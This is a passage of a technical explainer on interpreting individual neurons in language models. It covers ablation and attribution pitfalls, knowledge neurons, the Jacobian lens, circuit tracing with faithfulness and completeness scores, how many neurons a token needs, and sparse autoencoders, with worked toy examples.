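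Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduce the cost by replacing many examples with one. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT-2 Large, they averaged the final-layer vectors of 2,000 hateful sentences and gave the model the average as if it were the embedding of a token. They then removed each neuron in turn and calculated

E = Σ |log p_without(t) − log p_with(t)|, summed over a list of hate-related words t

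This takes one run per neuron instead of one for each combination of neuron and sentence. But the model never receives the averaged vector as an input, and the absolute value hides whether the neuron made the words more or less likely. The formula also leaves out any effect of the layers between the neuron's layer and the output.

### Two neurons that share an output

The scores can disagree even when the calculation is perfectly accurate. Suppose that two neurons both have an activation of 1, and that the output depends on them in one of these ways:

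y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

Both formulas give an output of 1. With the first, one active neuron is enough. Removing either h₁ or h₂ leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. With the second, both neurons must be active. Removing either one reduces the output to max(0, 0) = 0, so each has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to explain.

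Integrated gradients from zero raises both activations together, so their sum at each point is 2α. The first output rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so its gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and each neuron gets 0.5. The second output stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5 and then rises, so the two gradient values swap and each neuron again gets 0.5. The table also includes a case in which the neurons contribute separately.

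| Score for each neuron | min(1, h₁ + h₂) | max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | (h₁ + h₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Removing this neuron only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activating this neuron only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients give the same score to neurons that can replace each other, neurons that depend on each other, and neurons that do neither. Removing one neuron gives a different score in each case, but the scores are still ambiguous. A neuron scores 0 if the other neuron can replace it or if it has no connection to the output, and it scores 1 if the output needs both neurons or if it produces the whole output by itself. A single score per neuron therefore can't establish whether either neuron is enough or the output needs both. To find out, researchers also have to remove the neurons together or activate each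 one alone.

A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has too many combinations to ablate them all, so an ablation score of zero is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. Another neuron may produce the same output when the first is removed.

### The choice of baseline

We can ablate a neuron by replacing its activation with zero or with its average, and the results can differ widely if the neuron is rarely at zero. Suppose that a neuron with activation h adds 2h to the output, that its average activation is 5, and that its activation on this prompt is 5.2. Zero ablation gives an effect of 10.4, and mean ablation gives an effect of 0.4. The first is the neuron's whole contribution, most of which it makes on every prompt, and the second is how much more it adds on this prompt than on average. The second is usually more relevant to explaining why the model said "Austin" rather than something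 else.

Using the mean as a baseline can also hide an effect. If both neurons in the two-neuron examples average 0.5, replacing both with their averages leaves the first output at min(1, 1) = 1. The neurons appear to have no effect even together, although together they produce the entire output. For the second formula, replacing one neuron with its average lowers the output by 0.5 and replacing both lowers it by 1, so neurons that depend on each other appear to contribute half each. Integrated gradients from the same baseline give each neuron 0 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. Because the choice of baseline changes how the neurons appear to interact even when the network stays the same, researchers should report the baseline along with the score.

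### States that no input produces

A further problem is that ablation can put the network into a state that it never encountered in training. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are always equal on real text, and that the output is

y = h₁ + h₂ − 5 ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The last term is always zero on real text, so training does not correct it. If both activations are 1, the output is 2. Setting h₁ to zero produces 0 + 1 − 5 = −4. The output drops by 6, but only 1 of that is the neuron's ordinary contribution. The other 5 comes from a combination of activations that never occurs on real text. Activation maximization has the same problem when it fills an image with fine patterns.

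One common precaution is resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on a different prompt, so the new value is one the component does take. It wouldn't help in this example, because taking h₁ = 0 from a prompt where both neurons are at zero gives the same impossible combination of 0 and 1. It would help if the value itself were the problem, for example if zero were outside the neuron's usual range.

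An analysis can also appear to find a responsible neuron where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares some interpretability results with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper cites reports that attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

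Something similar can happen when researchers rank neurons. If 442,368 neurons had random scores from a normal distribution, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average. That score would look exceptional by itself, although some neuron was bound to score that high by chance. Researchers can guard against this by testing the chosen neurons on new prompts and by running the whole procedure on a network with random weights.

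### Later layers that compensate

Ablating a component of a language model changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that it could complete from factual knowledge, such as one about the baseball player Honus Wagner that ends with "professionally plays the sport of".

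The researchers compared two effects. The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the score of the top token if every later component keeps its normal output. Because the layers' contributions add up, it needs no ablation. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, the direct effect on token t is

direct effect = a × (w · u_t) / σ

where u_t is the vector that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for t, and σ is the rescaling factor applied just before. For example, if a is 4, w · u_t is 0.5 and σ is 2, the neuron directly adds 1 to the token's score. The total effect is what ablation measures, since the later components then respond to the change.

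McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This is surprising, because removing a component could also disrupt those that depend on it. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often began to contribute more to the same answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top token, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing.

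The following numbers are made up, but they show how the two responses combine:

| Component | Contribution before ablation | Contribution after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 10 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0 | 5 |
| Late MLP layers | −4 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

The direct effect is 10, but the total effect is 3 because the later layers restore 7 of the 10. In the real model, this restoration was strongest in the middle layers, where it made up for about 70% of the loss.

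The researchers expected ablation to identify important components, but found that the important components can be the ones whose removal does the least visible damage. They ask whether the component that produced the answer in the intact network is responsible for it, or the ones that would have replaced it after ablation. The intact network seems the better guide to what caused the answer, but the replacements also matter if we want to prevent that answer by editing the model.

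McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their 70% does not carry over to a single neuron. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary training text, though it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it occurred because the model rescales its state before calculating the final scores. When one contribution is removed and the state becomes shorter, the rescaling makes the remaining contributions count for more. This should happen with neurons too, but the change from removing just one would usually be tiny.

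The late MLP layers pose a separate difficulty for labeling neurons by what activates them. McGrath and colleagues point out that these layers respond to the model's own calculations, specifically to its upcoming output. A neuron that helps lower the score of whichever token is leading could be active on text about baseball, Paris or prime numbers. Judged by that text, the neuron would seem highly polysemantic, although its effect is always the same.

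### The sentiment neuron

Two well-known cases show what can go wrong when researchers infer a neuron's importance from how easy it is to interpret. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or a negative value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

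In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether the network kept its knowledge of sentiment in this one unit, as many people had concluded. Removing the unit from the classifier's inputs hardly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone.

These results fit the first two-neuron formula, in which activating one neuron is enough but removing it has no effect. The sentiment unit contained nearly all the information a classifier needed, and so did the rest of the network. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a separate classifier, not from the network while it generated text. Their experiment shows that information about sentiment was also available elsewhere, but not whether the network could have generated equally positive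 reviews without the unit. The original steering result is still evidence that the unit could influence the text, but not that it was solely responsible for the sentiment.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and others made a more ambitious claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which they presented at a conference in 2022. They looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts. The model had to fill in a missing word, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and each MLP neuron received the score

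Attr_i = h_i × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh_i)/∂h_i dα

where P(αh_i) is the probability of the correct word when the neuron has the activation αh_i. They kept the neurons whose score was above a threshold for many different wordings of the same fact.

The formula is called integrated gradients, but it changes only one neuron. Adding up the gradient of P as a single activation rises from 0 to h_i gives P(h_i) − P(0). The score is therefore the neuron's zero ablation effect on the probability, and like zero ablation, it misses both neurons when either one is enough to recall a fact. For the first two-neuron formula, moving h₁ alone while h₂ stays at 1 gives h₁ a score of 0, whereas moving both together gives it 0.5. Whether neurons are moved alone or together also matters for *Truth Neurons* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to look for neurons related to whether a model recognizes true statements.

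Suppressing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Suppressing neurons chosen by a simpler method had almost no effect. But a 29% drop may not change the model's answer. If the correct word starts with a probability of 0.60, it falls to about 0.43, and the model still gives that word unless another word is more probable.

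In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues found that edits to such neurons changed probabilities but were often too weak to change the answer. They also used the same method to find neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Few people would call grammatical agreement a fact stored in the model. Niu and colleagues argue that the neurons hold complex patterns that help produce the right word, and that "knowledge" is too strong a name for these patterns.

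This reply shows that the experiment could not distinguish a neuron that stores the fact from one that only makes the correct word more likely, perhaps because the word fits the grammar or the general subject. The neurons may still have been important. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) instead argues from the problems with knowledge neurons that learned features are better units than neurons for studying facts.

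### The Jacobian lens

Most of these studies begin with what activates a neuron, or with its effect on a chosen answer. Another approach starts with the neuron's output vector and examines what it generally makes the model output. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix that produces the final scores, skipping the remaining layers. It often works in late layers but can give meaningless results in early ones, because the layers it skips may transform the vector.

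Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to take those transformations into account. Write r_ℓ(t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. The researchers calculate how a small change in it would affect the final residual stream at the same position and at every later one, and take the average:

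J_ℓ = average of ∂r_final(t′)/∂r_ℓ(t), over 1,000 prompts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers after it. Applied to a neuron's output vector w, it gives each token v in the vocabulary the score

score(v) = u_v · (J_ℓ w)

where u_v is the vector that turns the final state into a score for v. The highest-scoring tokens are the neuron's readout. If the neuron's activation is negative, −w takes the place of w.

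Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, which at the end of the model are the scores for "John" and "Mary". A neuron in an early layer adds w = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Mary". But if later layers usually respond by adding 1 to the first entry and canceling the second, then J_ℓ w = (1, 0), and the J-lens gives "John".

The J-lens is closely related to gradient × activation. The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron's activation is w · ∂y/∂r, where ∂y/∂r is the output's gradient with respect to the residual stream on a given prompt. The J-lens replaces ∂y/∂r with an average over many unrelated prompts, so its readout describes a neuron's general tendency, which may differ from the neuron's effect on a particular prompt. If later layers make w count for "John" on half the prompts and equally against "John" on the other half, the effects cancel and the average is zero,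 even though the neuron affects the output on every prompt.

Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show that the lens finds directions that models use. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appeared in the readout. They swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. But *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reports that swapping one country for another produced the appropriate new capital, language or continent in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. A word in the readout is therefore a good hypothesis about what a vector does on a given prompt, but testing it requires an intervention.

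The lens can also return only single tokens, although many concepts have no one-token name, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to positions in the text whose gradients distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, clusters the activations, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and gives little weight to clusters with poor readouts.

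### What neurons add, according to Shone and Dunlap

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reconsider three objections to studying neurons: that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that the same concept looks different in different layers, and that facts involve too many neurons to trace. They read each neuron's output vector with the lens and tested the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

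They answer the first objection by reporting that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron's readout is "John" whether the prompt is about the password-cracking tool or the fourth Gospel.

This figure counts cases rather than neurons, and some neurons are active more often than others. If 5% of neurons always added two concepts but were active a fifth as often as the rest, they would account for only about 1% of cases.

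The lens could also fail to detect a second contribution. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the directions the lens can put into words account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. Much of the rest involves things like grammar and tracking position. In one experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal state while it was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently also represents the language in a form that the swap did not affect. A neuron could therefore add both a concept that the lens detects and a grammatical signal that the lens doesn't, and be counted as having one meaning.

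On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If adding the "John" vector several layers earlier or later still promotes "John", researchers can directly compare the outputs of neurons in different layers. The J-lens exists because later layers transform what earlier ones write, so this finding is a little surprising. The two are compatible if the transformation is mild in most layers and severe mainly in the early ones, where the logit lens works worst. A vector's main effect may also survive a transformation that would garble a readout of the whole residual stream, which contains thousands of contributions at once.

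### An answer or a different question?

Showing that a neuron's output has one meaning doesn't refute the criticism that its inputs are unrelated, so in that sense Shone and Dunlap address a different question. They have good reason to, because a neuron influences the model's answer only through its output. To explain why the model answered "John", it matters more that the neuron promotes "John" than that its inputs belong to two subjects.

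The original question still matters to anyone who uses a neuron as a detector. If an auditor used the "John" neuron as an alarm for password cracking, a question about the Gospels would set it off. In their companion article, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons both as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. As detectors, neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, their output vectors did about as well as vectors that researchers had trained for the purpose. We would expect this pattern if neurons are cleaner in what they add than in what excites them. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a classifier learns from labeled examples of exactly what it has to detect, an advantage unrelated to polysemanticity.

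The lens treats the token as the unit of meaning and has one direction for each, so a neuron that promotes "John" in both senses gets a single label. This is reasonable at the end of the model, where the task is to choose the next token and "John" is correct in both cases. In a middle layer, however, later neurons might process the addition as a reference to a person in one context and to a program in the other. *J-Space* lists words with several meanings among the lens's weaknesses.

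A more demanding test would combine the two sides. Researchers could ablate neurons that respond to two unrelated subjects, using prompts about each subject, and check whether the damage matches the prediction from the readout. For the "John" neuron, the score for "John" should fall on both kinds of prompt, while the model's other knowledge of password cracking and the Gospels stays intact. If ablation also made the model worse at explaining what the tool does, "John" would be an incomplete description of the neuron's output.

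### Facts that survive the loss of a neuron

Shone and Dunlap largely agree with the third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. They add that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their account, a model recalls a fact through several paths at once, and researchers can interpret each one.

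This helps explain the history of knowledge neurons. If several paths lead to the same answer, suppressing a few neurons should lower its probability and often leave the answer unchanged, as Niu and colleagues found. For the same reason, we can say that the "John" neuron contributes to the answer "John" on the Gospel prompt, but we can't conclude that the model would have answered differently without it.

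Ablation, like other interventions, may also make a fact disappear from the output without removing it from the model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

On a prompt about the fourth Gospel, many of the most active neurons will have something to do with the Bible, authors or names, whether or not they help produce the answer. Researchers should therefore compare the neurons that affect the answer with neurons that were equally active on the same prompt but made no difference when switched off. If both groups are related to the fact equally often, the relation reflects the subject of the prompt. If the neurons that made no difference are related to it much less often, a neuron's readable meaning helps predict whether the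 answer depends on it.

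## Counting the neurons that share a decision

A model's answer may stay the same when any single neuron is removed, yet still depend on a fairly small group of neurons. Researchers look for such groups by tracing circuits. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behavior, such as choosing "have" instead of "has" after a plural noun.

### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues use the following procedure, most of which comes from earlier work on circuits:

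1. Choose a number m that measures the behavior, such as the score for "have" minus the score for "has".
2. Calculate every neuron's attribution to m, and average it over a set of training examples.
3. Put the k neurons with the highest attributions into the circuit C.
4. On new examples, replace the activation of every neuron outside C with its average, and measure m.
5. Do the reverse: replace the activations of the neurons in C, keep all the others, and measure m again.

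Two scores then compare the circuit with the whole model:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(not C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the value for the intact model, m(∅) is the value after ablating every neuron, and m(C) and m(not C) are the results of steps 4 and 5. The researchers average the numerator and denominator of each fraction over all test examples before dividing. Faithfulness measures how much of the behavior the circuit produces without the other neurons. Completeness measures how much the other neurons produce without the circuit, so a low score is good, despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

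For example, suppose m is 4 for the intact model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85, the completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1.

The two-neuron outputs from the discussion of ablation show why researchers need both scores. Suppose again that both activations are 1 and ablation sets them to 0, and that the proposed circuit contains only the first neuron.

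| Output | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the neuron produces the whole output by itself, but the completeness of 1 means that something outside the circuit can too. In the second, removing the neuron eliminates the output, but the faithfulness of 0 means that the neuron cannot produce it alone. A circuit with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 in all three cases.

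The procedure may not find the smallest circuit, because it ranks neurons one at a time and ignores how they combine. A circuit of k neurons that scores well shows that k neurons are enough, though fewer might be. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that lower the score of the right answer, as neurons in late MLP layers often do.

### Choosing between "have" and "has"

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". They paired each opening with one that switched the subject between singular and plural, here "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they ranked units on 300 pairs and scored the circuits on 40 held-out pairs.

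They first ranked the units with integrated gradients. Even the circuits of MLP activations, about 100 times smaller than those of MLP outputs, were somewhat larger than circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders. This remaining gap closed when the researchers switched to an attribution rule called RelP. Jafari and others published the rule in 2025, and Arora and colleagues had developed it in parallel. A neuron's RelP score is

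(h_i − h′_i) × ∂m/∂h_i

where h′_i is the neuron's activation on the partner sentence. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which each nonlinear step multiplies its input by a constant. The constant has whatever value it takes on the current prompt:

| Step | What the copy holds constant |
|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | The number that the step divides by |
| SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) | σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 |
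| Attention | The weights that determine how much each token contributes |

The copy produces the same output as the model on that prompt but has different gradients. Freezing a factor replaces the slope at the current value with the slope of a straight line from zero to that value. In the earlier example y = min(1, h) with h = 2, that line has a slope of 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct effect of 1, the same result as integrated gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

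A gated neuron needs one more correction, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the example with g · x = 3 and u · x = −2, the frozen factor is about 0.95 and the activation is about −5.7. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives −5.7 for the gate and −5.7 for the up projection, which add up to −11.4, twice the activation. RelP's "half rule" halves the gradient here so that the contributions add up to −5.7. Without it, attribution would double every time a path passed through an MLP block.

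With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. RelP's advantage over other attribution rules may be specific to small units, because its average error of 0.08 only matched that of an existing gradient method on a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

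The figure of 200 includes a neuron once for each token at which it appears in the circuit. Neuron 12,056 of layer 19, for example, appears at the subject, at "near" and at "cars" in a circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, so it is counted three times. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so five words give about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

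Mean ablation helps keep this number small. The sentences of each type are very similar, so the average activations can already supply what they have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural, so it explains why the model preferred "have" to "has" but not why it produced a verb at all. In a version of the test without paired sentences, where the researchers set the other neurons to zero instead, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

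Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 respond to. At the subject and the word after it, they mostly found middle-layer neurons that respond to the grammatical number of the noun. At the last word before the verb, they found late-layer neurons for the number of the verb. The automated descriptions were less clear than the examples. For neuron 4,140 of layer 17, the strongest examples were plural nouns in several languages, but the description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". Someone relying on the descriptions could easily have concluded that this neuron had nothing to do with grammar.

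### From neurons to connections

A list of neurons isn't yet an account of how they produce the answer, because it leaves out which ones affect which. To measure a connection from neuron s to neuron t, Arora and colleagues calculate

flow = (contribution of s to t's activation / t's activation) × t's attribution

If neuron t has an activation of 4, of which neuron s contributes 1, and t's attribution to the output is 2, the flow from s to t is 0.5. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for the verb task, which can have up to 500,000 connections on each example. They needed about 100,000 of those connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many arrows would be unreadable, even though a few hundred neurons may be a short list.

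Their second case, the questions about state capitals, shows how much selection it takes to get a readable circuit. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five answers. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

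| Group | Example of what a neuron in it responds to |
|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. |
| State | Statehood |
| Dallas | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | No description given |
| Say a capital | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" |

Researchers at Anthropic had already found the same six roles in a Claude model, using learned features instead of neurons. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different models and methods. But Arora and colleagues knew of these roles when they chose and grouped the neurons, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

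The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top answer. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the answer in ways that fit their supposed roles, while intervening on the "State" group did not change it. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The "Say a capital" group includes neuron 8,079 of layer 23. In the experiment described earlier, intervening on that neuron alone could usually change the answer.

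The other 234 neurons also passed the attribution threshold, but the six groups don't account for their contribution. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe each group, which would make the choice of the 23 neurons less dependent on the researcher.

### Five units in a vision-language model

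Units can also matter as a group when none of them matters alone. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a sparse classifier on layer 31 to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, then ablated the five units that the classifier weighted most heavily. These units were entries of the layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons.

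*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a second write-up of the same work, reports that removing any one of the five units did not change the model's accuracy. Removing all five lowered it from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, while removing five random units had no effect. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%.

A drop of two percentage points on 200 questions is four answers, from 109 correct to 105. If exactly four answers changed and all got worse, a change this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. We would expect this pattern from units that can replace one another, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Repeating it with many random groups of five would show how often an arbitrary group produces the same drop.

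Mann and colleagues found even less dependence on particular units in two other models. PaliGemma's score on 100 questions fell from 97% to 96% after they removed 1,000 random units out of 2,048 in one layer. Qwen2-VL's score rose from 55% to 57% after they removed 2,000 out of 3,584. They interpret this as a sign that these models spread the relevant information over many units. But Qwen2-VL also did slightly better when they skipped the layer's MLP block, so that block may instead have contributed little to these questions.

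### How many neurons a token needs

A circuit only has to account for one choice, but we can also ask how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as it does with all of them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a router in every layer picks a few experts with 4,096 neurons in total, and a shared expert processes every token. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations of the 4,096 and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%.

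The result supports their practice of interpreting a neuron by its strong activations. If weak activations hardly affect the model's predictions, a description that ignores them may still cover most of what the neuron does. But losses on rare or difficult tasks can be larger than the average over ordinary text. The experiment also used one model and left the shared expert intact.

In November 2026, inneratom-ai replied with a study of 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without separate experts) and six with experts. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons per token still rose in every family:

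| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends in Gemma 3 follow from the models getting larger. The largest version has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs a bit more than half the share of them, so it needs about 20 times as many. Other factors also matter, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

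Whether neurons count as sparse depends on whether we care about the share of neurons needed or the number needed per token. The share measures how selective the model is, and it supports Tigges and colleagues' view, although the dense models needed much more than 7.8%. Larger models are harder to understand if we go by the number per token, which measures how much there would be to read. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 800 hours for a single token.

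The 7.8% figure also depends on how one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of the active neurons if the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai calculates. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. Some of the apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

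These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons of the verb circuit, but the results are compatible. The verb circuit only has to separate two forms of a verb, while a whole model has to get the spelling, grammar, subject and style of ordinary text right to keep its loss low. It also has to do this without even the average activations of the ablated neurons. Both studies of whole models also rank neurons by the size of their activations rather than by their effects. A strongly active neuron may have a short output vector and contribute little, so a ranking by effect might need fewer neurons.

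### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a concept involves many neurons, researchers can try to find the combination that represents it and study that instead. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite a layer's activations h in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

h′ = W_dec f + b

The encoder W_enc turns the activations into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero. The decoder W_dec turns the list back into an approximation h′ of the original activations, and each of its columns is the direction of one feature. The constants b and c are also learned. In the basic version, training minimizes

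|h − h′|² + λ Σ f_j

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

An autoencoder can separate three features stored in two neurons as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose it has learned the three directions and its constants are zero. When only feature B is present, the neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The encoder takes their dot products with the three directions, which are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. The autoencoder thus represents the activations of two polysemantic neurons as three features, with only B active, and the decoder recovers those activations exactly.

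Bricken, Templeton and others applied the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to the small one-layer language model whose median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. One of its 512 neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The autoencoder split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew. The Hebrew feature is a good argument for the method, because Hebrew text did not appear among the top examples of any neuron. A researcher who inspected the neurons one by one would have had no reason to suspect that the model represented Hebrew.

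### What learned features cost

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, so the number 4,000 is not a discovery about the model. Bricken, Templeton and others tried sizes from 512 to about 131,000. In a larger autoencoder, a feature often splits into several. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Each version is readable, but the method gives us no way to determine which one the model uses.

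The penalty on feature values can also change what the features mean. When A and B are both present in the 120-degree code, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. Rebuilding them from A and B requires both features at 1, for a total of 2. A single new feature for "A and B" could rebuild them with a total of 1, so the penalty favors adding it even if the model treats A and B separately.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and others describe a similar effect in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the autoencoder can lower the penalty by encoding the first letter in the "short" feature and leaving the S feature at zero. The S feature then looks reliable in most examples but fails on particular words for no visible reason. Researchers call this absorption, and it can make a feature a misleading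 detector even when its description fits nearly all of its activations.

Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could increase this loss.

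A common way of reporting the autoencoder's error makes it look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder, and 12 when researchers set the layer to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" 9.5 of a possible 10, or 95%, although an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is a severe loss of ability. In a reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but cautioned that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

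We can put the sparsification test on the same scale. On the scaling curve from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 corresponds to training with about a third of the compute. This conversion is rough, since Qwen's curve may be different. It suggests that removing the weak activations does more harm than "2.9%" sounds, but much less than inserting an autoencoder did in 2024. Neurons also have the advantage that keeping all of them introduces no error.

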